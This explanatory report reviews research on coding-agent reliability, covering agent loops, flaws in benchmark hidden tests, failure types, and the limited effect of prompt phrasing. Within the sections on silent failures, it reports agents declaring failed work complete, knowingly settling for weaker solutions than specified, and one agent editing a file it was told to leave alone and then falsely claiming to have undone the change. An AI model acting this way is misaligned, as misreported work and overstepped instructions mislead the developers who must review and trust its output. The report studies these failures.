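# Reliability of AI coding assistants: when careful prompting and examples help, and when they are not worth the effort

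## How coding assistants work and how their output is scored

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write or change code at a person's request. Early ones mostly completed the line or function a programmer was typing. Many current ones are coding agents, which read a project's files, run commands and edit code over many steps before returning a result. The result usually looks right but can fail on a detail, such as an identifier in the wrong format or a project rule that the request never mentioned. Developers try to prevent this with longer requests, examples, files of standing instructions and tidier code. Whether these measures help depends on what text reaches the model, and the evidence depends on how researchers judge whether code is correct.

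### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer with a small web service for managing tasks asks a coding assistant to "add an endpoint that returns a task." An endpoint is an address where a web service answers requests, in this case `/projects/<id>/tasks/<id>`. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four coding agents a very similar request. The repository (the folder that holds a project's code) contained six endpoints, three for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file, plus a data model and the database setup.

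The developer's request is a small part of what the model receives. The rest comes from the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and determines what text it sees. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. Codex inserts instructions for the particular model, descriptions of the available tools, rules on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions and the name of the current folder before the request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Together with the request, these make up the prompt. The context is everything the model can see when it writes, including files and command output that arrive later. Software converts the text into tokens, the units that models process and providers charge for. A token is often a word or part of one.

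The model then generates either a message for the user or a tool call, which is an instruction for the harness to run something. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle is the agent loop. For the endpoint, a typical run would go roughly like this:

1. The agent lists the repository's files and opens the ones that look relevant, such as `tasks_list.py` and the data model. Their text joins the context.
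2. It creates a file for the new endpoint and connects it to the rest of the service.
3. It runs the project's tests, reads any error messages and edits again.
4. It writes a message along the lines of "I added the endpoint", and the loop ends.

The loop can reach step 4 without any outside check. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, this kind of loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context. That judgment is a weak guarantee that the code works. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that all four models it tested submitted patches (sets of code changes) far more often than they solved the task. GPT-5, for example, solved it in 44% of its runs.

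The endpoint also shows how much a short request leaves open. The request doesn't specify whether the task's identifier should be returned as the number 1 or the text "1". When Zhu and colleagues removed all six existing endpoints, so that the agents had nothing to imitate, all 60 runs of this test returned a number. That is the most direct option in Python, and it is harmless unless the program receiving it expects text.

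Each round of the loop makes the prompt longer, but the model's context window limits how many tokens one call can use. Near that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then be lost. Longer prompts also cost more, although providers can reuse computation for the unchanged part. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 138 tasks from real projects. Without an instruction file, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 41 steps and $1.15 per task, while Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged about 12 steps and $0.38.

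The harness affects correctness as well as cost. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), one Mistral model's score fell by 23.2 percentage points when its harness offered only a command line. Much of the drop came from failures before the model wrote any code, as the share of failed runs that never located the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same written guides in two harnesses, and it passed 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues more broadly that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. A model's score in one harness therefore may not carry over to another.

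### Where a person can add effort

A developer who wants a better endpoint can intervene at several points. The timings below for instruction files and skills follow Claude Code's documentation.

| Where the effort goes | In the endpoint example | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | A role ("you are a senior engineer") or "think step by step" | With the request |
| Content of the request | "Return the identifier as a string" | With the request |
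| Worked example | A sample of correct code, `"id": str(task.id)` | With the request |
| Existing code | Cleaner or more consistent endpoint files | When the agent opens those files |
| Instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` | A standing rule about identifier formats | In every session |
| Skill, a reusable guide to one kind of task | A guide to adding endpoints to this service | A short description at the start, the full text on use |
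| Checking afterwards | Running tests, reading the changes | Only if someone feeds the findings back |

Every method in the table except checking works by changing the text in the model's context, without retraining the model. These methods can therefore supply a fact the model lacks, but it is less obvious that they can make the model more careful with facts it already has.

### Scoring with hidden tests

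To compare these measures, researchers need to judge thousands of programs without reading each one, so they usually run hidden tests. These are short programs, never shown to the agent, that run the new code and compare its behavior with the expected result. For the endpoint, a hidden test might create a task, fetch it through the new address and check that the right task comes back. Zhu and colleagues wrote tests that accept the identifier as a number or as text, because their request permitted both.

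Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known collection of such tasks, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and edited the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. Its patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

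One task, `django-10973`, is to change how the web framework Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database, so that it uses Python's `subprocess.run` and passes the password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the human fix converts the password with `str()`. A patch without that conversion works for the password "secret" but breaks if the settings store the password as the number 12345.

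The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the code passes all hidden tests. Because a model can produce different code each time, many studies run each task more than once and report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Generate n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then

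pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. Suppose that 2 of 5 attempts pass. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The final figure averages this over all tasks. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64. It is biased downward, since it allows the same failed attempt to count twice in a pair.

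A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, but achieving the second figure in practice would require a perfect judge who already has the tests. For a developer with a single patch to review, the relevant measure is pass@1, the ordinary pass rate averaged over attempts. Where reliability matters, a stricter measure counts a task as solved only if every run succeeds. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *AM-Bench* with two imaginary agents. One solves every task in exactly one of three runs, and the other solves a third of the tasks in all three. Both average 33%, but the first scores 100% on pass@3 and 0% on the stricter measure, while the second scores 33% on both.

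### When the tests are wrong

Hidden tests can be too lenient. Django's original tests for the password task tried only text passwords, and Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that passed without the conversion. They wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from the original collection with the help of software engineers. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) collects earlier, lower estimates of 7.8% and 12.75%. The studies examined different agents, so the true rate for any one agent is hard to determine. Stronger tests can also introduce errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because they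 were tied to the human fix.

Tests can also be too strict, the main finding of OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation. One task for the code checker Pylint, for example, fails any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out, as in a task from the mathematics library SymPy that describes one bug but has tests for three.

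These percentages apply only to tasks that a model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. They imply that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory, so a pass may reflect recall.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision flagged 200 tasks, and a separate panel of engineers flagged 249. The problems again included overly strict tests and missing requirements, as well as misleading descriptions and tests that incomplete fixes could pass.

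These flaws can bias a study of whether extra prompting effort helps, even if it runs the same tasks and tests with and without an instruction file. If a test requires the name `get_annotation`, a longer request can raise the score just by mentioning that name. Lenient tests can hide an improvement, since reminding the model to convert the password would not raise the score on Django's original tests. Even sound tests check only behavior, which is one reason project maintainers reject some code that passes them.

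### How old is a result?

Models change quickly, so the date of an experiment matters. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested successive models on the same 199 tasks, counting a pass when the project's existing tests and any that the agent added all succeeded. The pass rate rose from 42.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 64.8% with Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% with GPT-5.4 to 58.8% with GPT-5.5. A prompting technique that made up for a weakness in GPT-4o may therefore do little for newer models.

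The publication date can mislead, too. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, for example, worked with small open models such as Qwen2.5-Coder, which dates from 2024. The main generations are:

- **2023:** GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the models in the original SWE-bench experiments. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of tasks.
- **2024:** GPT-4o, released in May.
- **Second half of 2025:** GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the last two.
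- **First half of 2026:** GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which appear in TensorBench.
- **Experiments published in October 2026:** GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 in Zhu and colleagues' study, with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 in AM-Bench.
- **December 2026:** Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models.

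## Why plausible code gets details wrong

When a coding assistant gets something wrong, the code often still runs, resembles the code around it and comes with a confident summary. The error may affect only one requirement or one line. These errors have several causes, and a better prompt can prevent only some of them.

### Four ways a detail fails

The agent can misread the request. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 tasks in which a simulated user revealed the requirements bit by bit. In one case, the user specified that an `Invalid` object stores its errors as a tuple, Python's fixed list of values. The agent's code treated a tuple passed to `Invalid` as a single error, so two errors passed in together would count as one.

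An agent can also plan a correct implementation and then write a weaker one. An agent extending the Python library cattrs first planned a method that left valid fields alone, as the request required, but then wrote one that could overwrite them.

A third possibility is a local logic error, where the agent interprets the requirement correctly but writes faulty code for it. Another simulated user in Raghavendra and colleagues' work wanted several data streams to share one connection, with counters for the traffic. The agent added the counters, but the one for bytes sent stayed at zero.

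Finally, generated code can break a project rule that the request doesn't mention. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Tiktoken, a library that converts text into tokens. Its existing code includes a recovery step for surrogates, which are codes that stand for half a character and cannot be encoded alone. Only that code and a comment beside it suggest that new encoding functions need the same step. A function without it would work on ordinary text but could crash on text that contains a stray surrogate. An agent that follows existing code may also copy its bugs.

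These errors are hard to notice because the agent's later work is consistent with them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a repository.

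### Silent failures

In *Confident and Wrong*, Aman Mehta measured how often agents deliver wrong code as finished work. Mehta took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, and had four models attempt each task five times in a minimal harness. That made 1,000 runs, and another 750 tested extra instructions. A task counts as a "silent semantic failure" for a model if the model submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed the tests.

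| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that solved the task | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of failed runs that were silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Gemini submitted patches least often but solved more tasks than GPT-5. Its failures were also easier to spot, because in many of them it never submitted a patch.

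One silent failure involved Astropy, an astronomy library that converted certain arrays to a different type when a user added them to a table. The human fix changed four lines to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. It made this mistake in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time, and GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

Other tasks showed similar repetition. Mehta measured the share of code tokens that failed patches had in common. Among GPT-5's silent failures, this share averaged 0.36 for patches for the same task and 0.05 for patches for different tasks. Mehta calls the repeated patches "nearly identical", but 0.36 is too low for that, and patches for different tasks would differ anyway. Better evidence is that on most tasks, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed. A developer who reruns a request and gets the same answer has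 therefore learned little about whether it is correct.

All four models failed the same eight tasks in every run. Mehta attributes this to the obvious reading of these issues, which leads away from the real fix. But faulty tests like those OpenAI found in this benchmark could account for some of these failures.

Mehta also gave agents the original bug reports for ten tasks where the human fix was already in the code. The right response was to notice that the bug was gone and submit nothing. With 50 runs per model, every model submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code alone in 40%. The test is somewhat harsh, because the report asserted that a bug existed and even a harmless change counted as a failure. Still, it suggests that agents often accept a developer's mistaken diagnosis.

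Could a short warning before the first edit help? Mehta tried two:

- **State the problem first.** The agent had to explain its understanding of the bug and its plan. Claude's solve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.
- **Write a failing test first.** GPT-5's solve rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, while its average run grew from 10.5 to 17.2 steps. Its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16.

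Neither instruction gives the agent new information. If it has misread the issue, it can repeat the misreading in its plan or its test. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes an example in which a newer model, Qwen 3.8 Max, was building email software and reversed the order of the arguments in a command for moving messages. The workspace contained the official standard with the correct order, but the agent had written a test with the wrong order and changed its code to match the test.

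Newer models still report failed work as finished. Zeng and colleagues gave nine models 69 long projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, that could take hours apiece. In 52% of failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Such reports were only weak evidence of success, because 57% of the steps with one had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. They were wrong 26% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% of the time for Grok 4.7. These projects are much harder than a typical bug fix, so everyday failure rates should be lower.

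Users report similar problems outside benchmarks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies 547 confirmed safety incidents in the public issue trackers of coding tools. In 86 of them, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and later said it had undone the change when it hadn't. People tend to report serious problems, so these counts can't show how common such claims are.

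### Settling for a weaker solution

In the Astropy example, the agents apparently never arrived at the right reading. In other cases, an agent considers a correct solution and rejects it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this "specification satisficing", borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Their definition has three conditions:

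1. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement as the task states it.
2. It commits to a different choice that does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts that choice for a reason of its own, which does not follow from the task.

Their main example is a task in cattrs, a library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to return a partial result when some fields fail to convert. A method called `refine` should then fix the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. For example, if `a` converts to 1 but `b` and `c` fail, calling `refine` with `b = 2` and `a = 9` should set `b` to 2 and leave `a` as 1.

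The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first planned to apply new data only to failed fields. That plan would have discarded the original error for `c`, which the agent wanted to keep even though the task didn't require it. So it merged all the new data with the original input, which lets the new value 9 overwrite the original 1. In its reasoning, it described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of the 69 hidden tests. The agent could have kept the error and still written correct code by merging only the new data for failed fields.

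Here the agent reinterpreted the requirement. Wang and Zhang identify three other types of reason: the agent assumes that some cases won't arise, decides that a weaker version is good enough, or sees a conflict with another requirement.

To find and correct these choices, they developed SATISFIX, which interrupts the agent just before it writes code. The first message, falsely presented as coming from the people who wrote the task, asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. This lets the agent report a choice as an adviser on the task description, without having to call it a mistake. The second message corrects the false attribution and explains that the task has not changed. It also asks the agent to list alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the task. The final message tells the agent to carry out the checks and finish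 the work.

Of 113 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These are rough counts of how often satisficing occurs, since they include cases where the agent was still undecided and the question may encourage reports. Two AI agents also did the labeling, and a human author checked only the cases where they disagreed.

Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three existing ways of having an agent check its own work. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged over four runs of the 113 tasks.

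| Method | What the agent does | Pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | Completes the task as usual | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| Self-Refine | Criticizes and revises its work over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| DeCRIM | Checks its work against a list of requirements | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its work | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its departures from the task, then rechecks them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

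The adviser role seems to matter most. In a single run of each version, SATISFIX passed 49.6% of tasks. Without the role it passed 43.4%, the same as the unmodified agent, and without the recheck it passed 47.8%. The larger difference is only seven tasks, so there is less evidence for why the method works than that it works. With SATISFIX, DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse than the unmodified agent on tasks where it reconsidered three or more such choices, passing 44.4% of them compared with 54.2%.

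One plausible reason this helped when Mehta's warnings did not is that an agent that has settled for a good-enough option already has the correct one in its context and can return to it. An agent that misread the request from the start may not have the correct option to return to. The models and tasks were different, so a direct comparison is risky.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Hidden tests also miss some wrong details, particularly those that matter to the people who maintain a project. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

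Because maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

After this correction, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average, compared with about 35 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests.

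The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or did not properly fix the issue, some broke unrelated code, and others had poor code quality, such as needless length or a failure to follow the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality in many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

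The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches.

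### Information gap or execution failure?

When code is wrong because a fact the model needs is missing from its context (an information gap), a better prompt can supply that fact. A better prompt usually can't fix an execution failure, in which the fact is in the context but the model still writes the wrong code.

Raghavendra and colleagues describe a task for the book catalog Open Library in which the agent lacked information it needed. The user asked for a function that checks a cover image's web address against a list of allowed sites, and the agent wrote one that needed both the address and the list. The hidden tests also called the function with the address alone, which required a built-in default list. The user had never mentioned this default, so the agent could not have known the tests required it, however carefully it worked.

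The traffic counter and the cattrs method were execution failures, since the requirements were in the agents' instructions. The other two types of error can come from either missing information or poor execution. Misreading a request is an execution failure if the request has only one reasonable meaning, but if it has two, the agent may not have been told which one the developer intended. Breaking an unwritten rule like Tiktoken's is an execution failure if the agent opened the file that shows the rule. If it didn't, naming the file in the request may be enough to prevent the error.

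*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents respond to new information and to reports of failure. The study ran 12 models on 61 tasks in which a simulated user added requirements over time. When a requirement contained previously unavailable information, agents implemented it on the first try in 77.3% of cases. When a stage failed its checks and the user reported the failure, agents fully repaired it within two attempts in only 15.4% of cases. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers a single new requirement, while a repaired stage had to meet every requirement so far. The failed stages were also likely to be the harder ones.

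Execution failures appear to be more common in benchmarks, which usually supply most of the necessary information:

- Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. Coding errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misreadings about 14%. Requirements that the user never gave made up about 12%.
- Zhao and colleagues found that in 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted without checking. In another 24.0%, it lacked knowledge of a subject or tool, some of which a prompt might have supplied.
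- Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise attributed near misses to implementation skill rather than missing knowledge.

Everyday requests leave out more than benchmark tasks do, so information gaps are probably more common in practice. A developer can usually tell which kind of failure has occurred by working through four steps:

1. **State the broken requirement as one fact.** For the task endpoint described earlier, this might be "the identifier must be text." A vague complaint such as "the response is wrong" gives nothing to search for.
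2. **Look for that fact in what the model saw.** This includes the request, any instruction files, the files the agent opened and the output of its commands. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the session record. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), questions about the state of a task were answerable from the agents' reports 52.0% of the time, and from the full record 92.7% of the time.
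3. **If the fact is missing, add it and start again from the original code.** Changing nothing else makes the result easier to interpret. Several successful runs after several failures would point to an information gap. One success could be luck.
4. **If the fact is present, find where the agent went wrong.** It may have misunderstood the fact, knowingly departed from it or written faulty code. Where the harness shows the model's reasoning, phrases like "likely acceptable" are a useful clue.

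Suppose the endpoint returns an identifier as the number 1, but the program that calls it expects the string "1". If the expected format appears only in the calling program's code, which the agent never saw, the developer can add "return the identifier as a string" to the request. If the request already said so, a longer version would add no information, and the developer would do better to correct the line and add a test that checks for a string.

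## Phrasing, personas and step-by-step instructions

The easiest thing for a developer to change is the wording of the request. They can open with "you are a senior engineer", ask the model to think step by step, put a rule in capitals, or add a compliment or a threat. None of these changes adds a fact about the task. For the task endpoint, calling the model a senior engineer doesn't specify whether the identifier should be a number or text. Such phrasing can only help by getting the model to make better use of the information it already has.

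People had plausible reasons to expect that:

| Wording | Example | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are an expert on software programming" | Training text contains both expert and careless code, and the label might steer the model toward the expert kind |
| Chain of thought | "Think step by step" | The model writes out intermediate steps and can then build on them |
| Contrastive reasoning | A correct explanation followed by a wrong one | The contrast might show which mistakes to avoid |
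| Emphasis | "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" | Earlier models sometimes overlooked plain instructions |
| Flattery or pressure | "I really admire your skill in coding" | Models learn from human writing, where tone and quality of reply may go together |

Chain of thought had the clearest rationale. A model writes one token at a time, each based on the text before it, so it has to commit to an approach immediately unless it writes a plan before the code. Since late 2024, however, AI companies have also trained reasoning models, which produce reasoning steps on their own before they answer.

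### Early tests on GPT-4o and o1-mini

In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) tested a persona, a step-by-step instruction and three additions that, unlike those two, give the model information: two examples of input and output, a list of available packages, and the function's signature, which is the line that gives its name and parameters. The researchers took 221 Python functions from real projects and wrote 32 prompts for each, one for every combination of the five techniques. They ran the resulting 7,072 prompts, a dataset called CodePromptEval, three times each on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small.

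The description of one task, "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format", leaves many details unspecified. The signature, `def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`, shows that the function also accepts a time zone. An example shows the output format by giving `01:15:23+01:00` as the result for the inputs 4523 and 3600. (The example contains a mistake, because 1 hour, 15 minutes and 23 seconds is 4,523 seconds, not nanoseconds.) The persona and the step-by-step instruction add no such details about the task.

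GPT-4o did best with the signature and examples together, passing 57.5% of tasks. It did worst with the step-by-step instruction alone, at 47.1%. Most of the gain came from the signature, since adding both the examples and the step-by-step instruction to it raised the pass rate by only 0.1 points. GPT-4o did worse with all five techniques than with just the signature and examples. Across all combinations, neither the persona nor the step-by-step instruction had a statistically significant effect on correctness for any of the three models.

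The errors help explain why. Without a signature, functions often crashed because the model had guessed the wrong number or order of parameters. The hidden tests call each function in one particular way, which the model could not work out by reasoning. The signature supplied that information, though the model needed it partly because of how the tests were written. A developer with no existing code to fit might accept any sensible order.

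The persona slightly improved code quality but slightly reduced correctness. Its text described a developer who avoids "code smells" (signs of poor structure) and writes simple, clean code, which amounts to a request for clean code. The experiment didn't test that request without the role, so the role itself may not have caused the improvement.

Phrasing made even less difference for a reasoning model. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on the 164 short problems of the HumanEval benchmark. Asking for a chain of thought before the answer raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 90.4% to 91.5%, or about two more problems. It raised o1-mini's from 93.9% to 94.1%, which amounts to one extra problem in one of three runs.

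The o1-mini result is an imperfect test of "think step by step". OpenAI's restrictions prevented the researchers from asking o1-mini for its reasoning, so they gave it reasoning from GPT-4o instead. The model also had room to improve on only ten problems.

Wang and colleagues then examined why more elaborate methods worked. AgentCoder, which has separate agents write code and tests, raised GPT-4o's pass rate to 96.3%. The improvement came from running the tests and using the feedback to repair the code. When the researchers kept AgentCoder's prompts but removed those steps, the rate fell to 87.8%, below that of the plain request.

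They tried an expert persona only on a different task, writing one-sentence summaries of code. For Java, the persona raised GPT-4o's average rating from 4.14 to 4.44 out of 5 but lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.98. An AI model gave these ratings, so they are weak evidence about whether a persona would produce working code.

### Do prompting techniques age?

If phrasing compensates for a model's weaknesses, it should matter less as models improve. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested this idea by rerunning part of CodePromptEval on three pairs of models, each with an older and a newer member of the same family. They compared a plain request with four alternatives:

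- Two examples of input and output.
- An instruction to think "carefully and logically" and explain the answer step by step.
- Contrastive reasoning, which combined that instruction with two correct examples and two wrong explanations. The researchers made the wrong explanations by shuffling the variables, numbers and function names in correct ones.
- The step-by-step instruction plus a request to express all the reasoning in code, adapted from a technique called program of thought.

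The study used 195 tasks, after 23 of the original 218 were dropped because of problems such as answers that contained no code. Each model answered every prompt three times.

The paper reports changes relative to the plain request's score, which makes them look larger than they are. For example, the "11.0%" gain from examples with GPT-3.5 Turbo is 9 more solved tasks than the plain request's 82, a rise of 4.6 percentage points. The table below converts the results to solved tasks out of 195, averaged over the three runs.

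| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive reasoning | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |

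The GPT results best fit the idea that prompting techniques help less with newer models. In individual runs, including two examples in the prompt added 7 to 9 solved tasks for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 to 4 for GPT-4o. Contrastive reasoning kept more of its benefit, adding 5 to 10 tasks for GPT-4o. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have internalized much of what structured prompts used to provide, and they advise developers to re-evaluate their prompts whenever they adopt a new model.

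That advice is sensible, but the evidence for aging is thin. The biggest problem is that the decline almost disappears when the original figures are used. In Khojah and colleagues' data on the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o rose from 47.7% with a plain request to 51.6% with examples. That gain of about eight tasks is nearly the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's in the newer study.

GPT-4o also scored 6.5 points lower on average in the newer study than in the original. That is about 13 tasks, more than any technique in the table added or removed. The cause is unclear, but Rudyk and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and reached the model through an intermediary service, and either choice might have lowered the scores.

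Examples hurt Qwen2 but slightly helped Qwen2.5, the opposite of what we would expect if examples became less useful in newer models. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Mistral 7B has 7 billion, so size alone could explain the differences between them. The analysis also includes no significance tests, and many of the changes are within the range of ordinary variation. For example, Qwen2.5 solved 69 tasks in one run and 75 in another with the same plain request.

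The instruction "think step by step" helped only Mistral 7B. It already had no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can hardly have become less useful with later GPT models.

The contrastive prompt includes two correct examples as well as wrong explanations, so it adds information, even though it looks like the best evidence that phrasing helps. In a fairer comparison, against the correct examples alone, it solved about five more tasks with GPT-4o and three more with Qwen2.5, made almost no difference with Qwen2 and Mistral Large, and did worse with the other two models. The wrong explanations may have helped GPT-4o, but they didn't help consistently across models.

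None of the six models is a reasoning model, and all date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (Al Mamun et al., 2026) compares prompting strategies on two sets of short problems and includes some newer open models. Across eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-Coder 30B, a step-by-step prompt averaged 63.9% and a direct request 61.8%. Having the model divide each problem into parts and solve them in order averaged only 57.9% and used about five times as much energy as the direct request.

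Mehta's experiment from the previous section had a similar result for stronger models working as agents. Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 explain the bug and their plan before editing barely changed their solve rates.

### Flattery, favors and threats

Some developers praise their coding assistants, plead with them or threaten them. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the code. They took seven tactics from research on how people influence one another at work and turned each into a few sentences placed before the task. One prompt flattered the model, and others offered it credit, cited official policy or asked for a favor "as a friend". The pressure prompt warned of "very negative consequences" and added "I will be watching you", while a second version promised a later review instead. The neutral prompt only asked for a solution.

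Pressure tends to backfire with people, while praise and rational arguments are associated with better work. A model could show a similar pattern without having feelings about the request. If threatening messages in its training text tend to come before hasty replies, it may reproduce that association.

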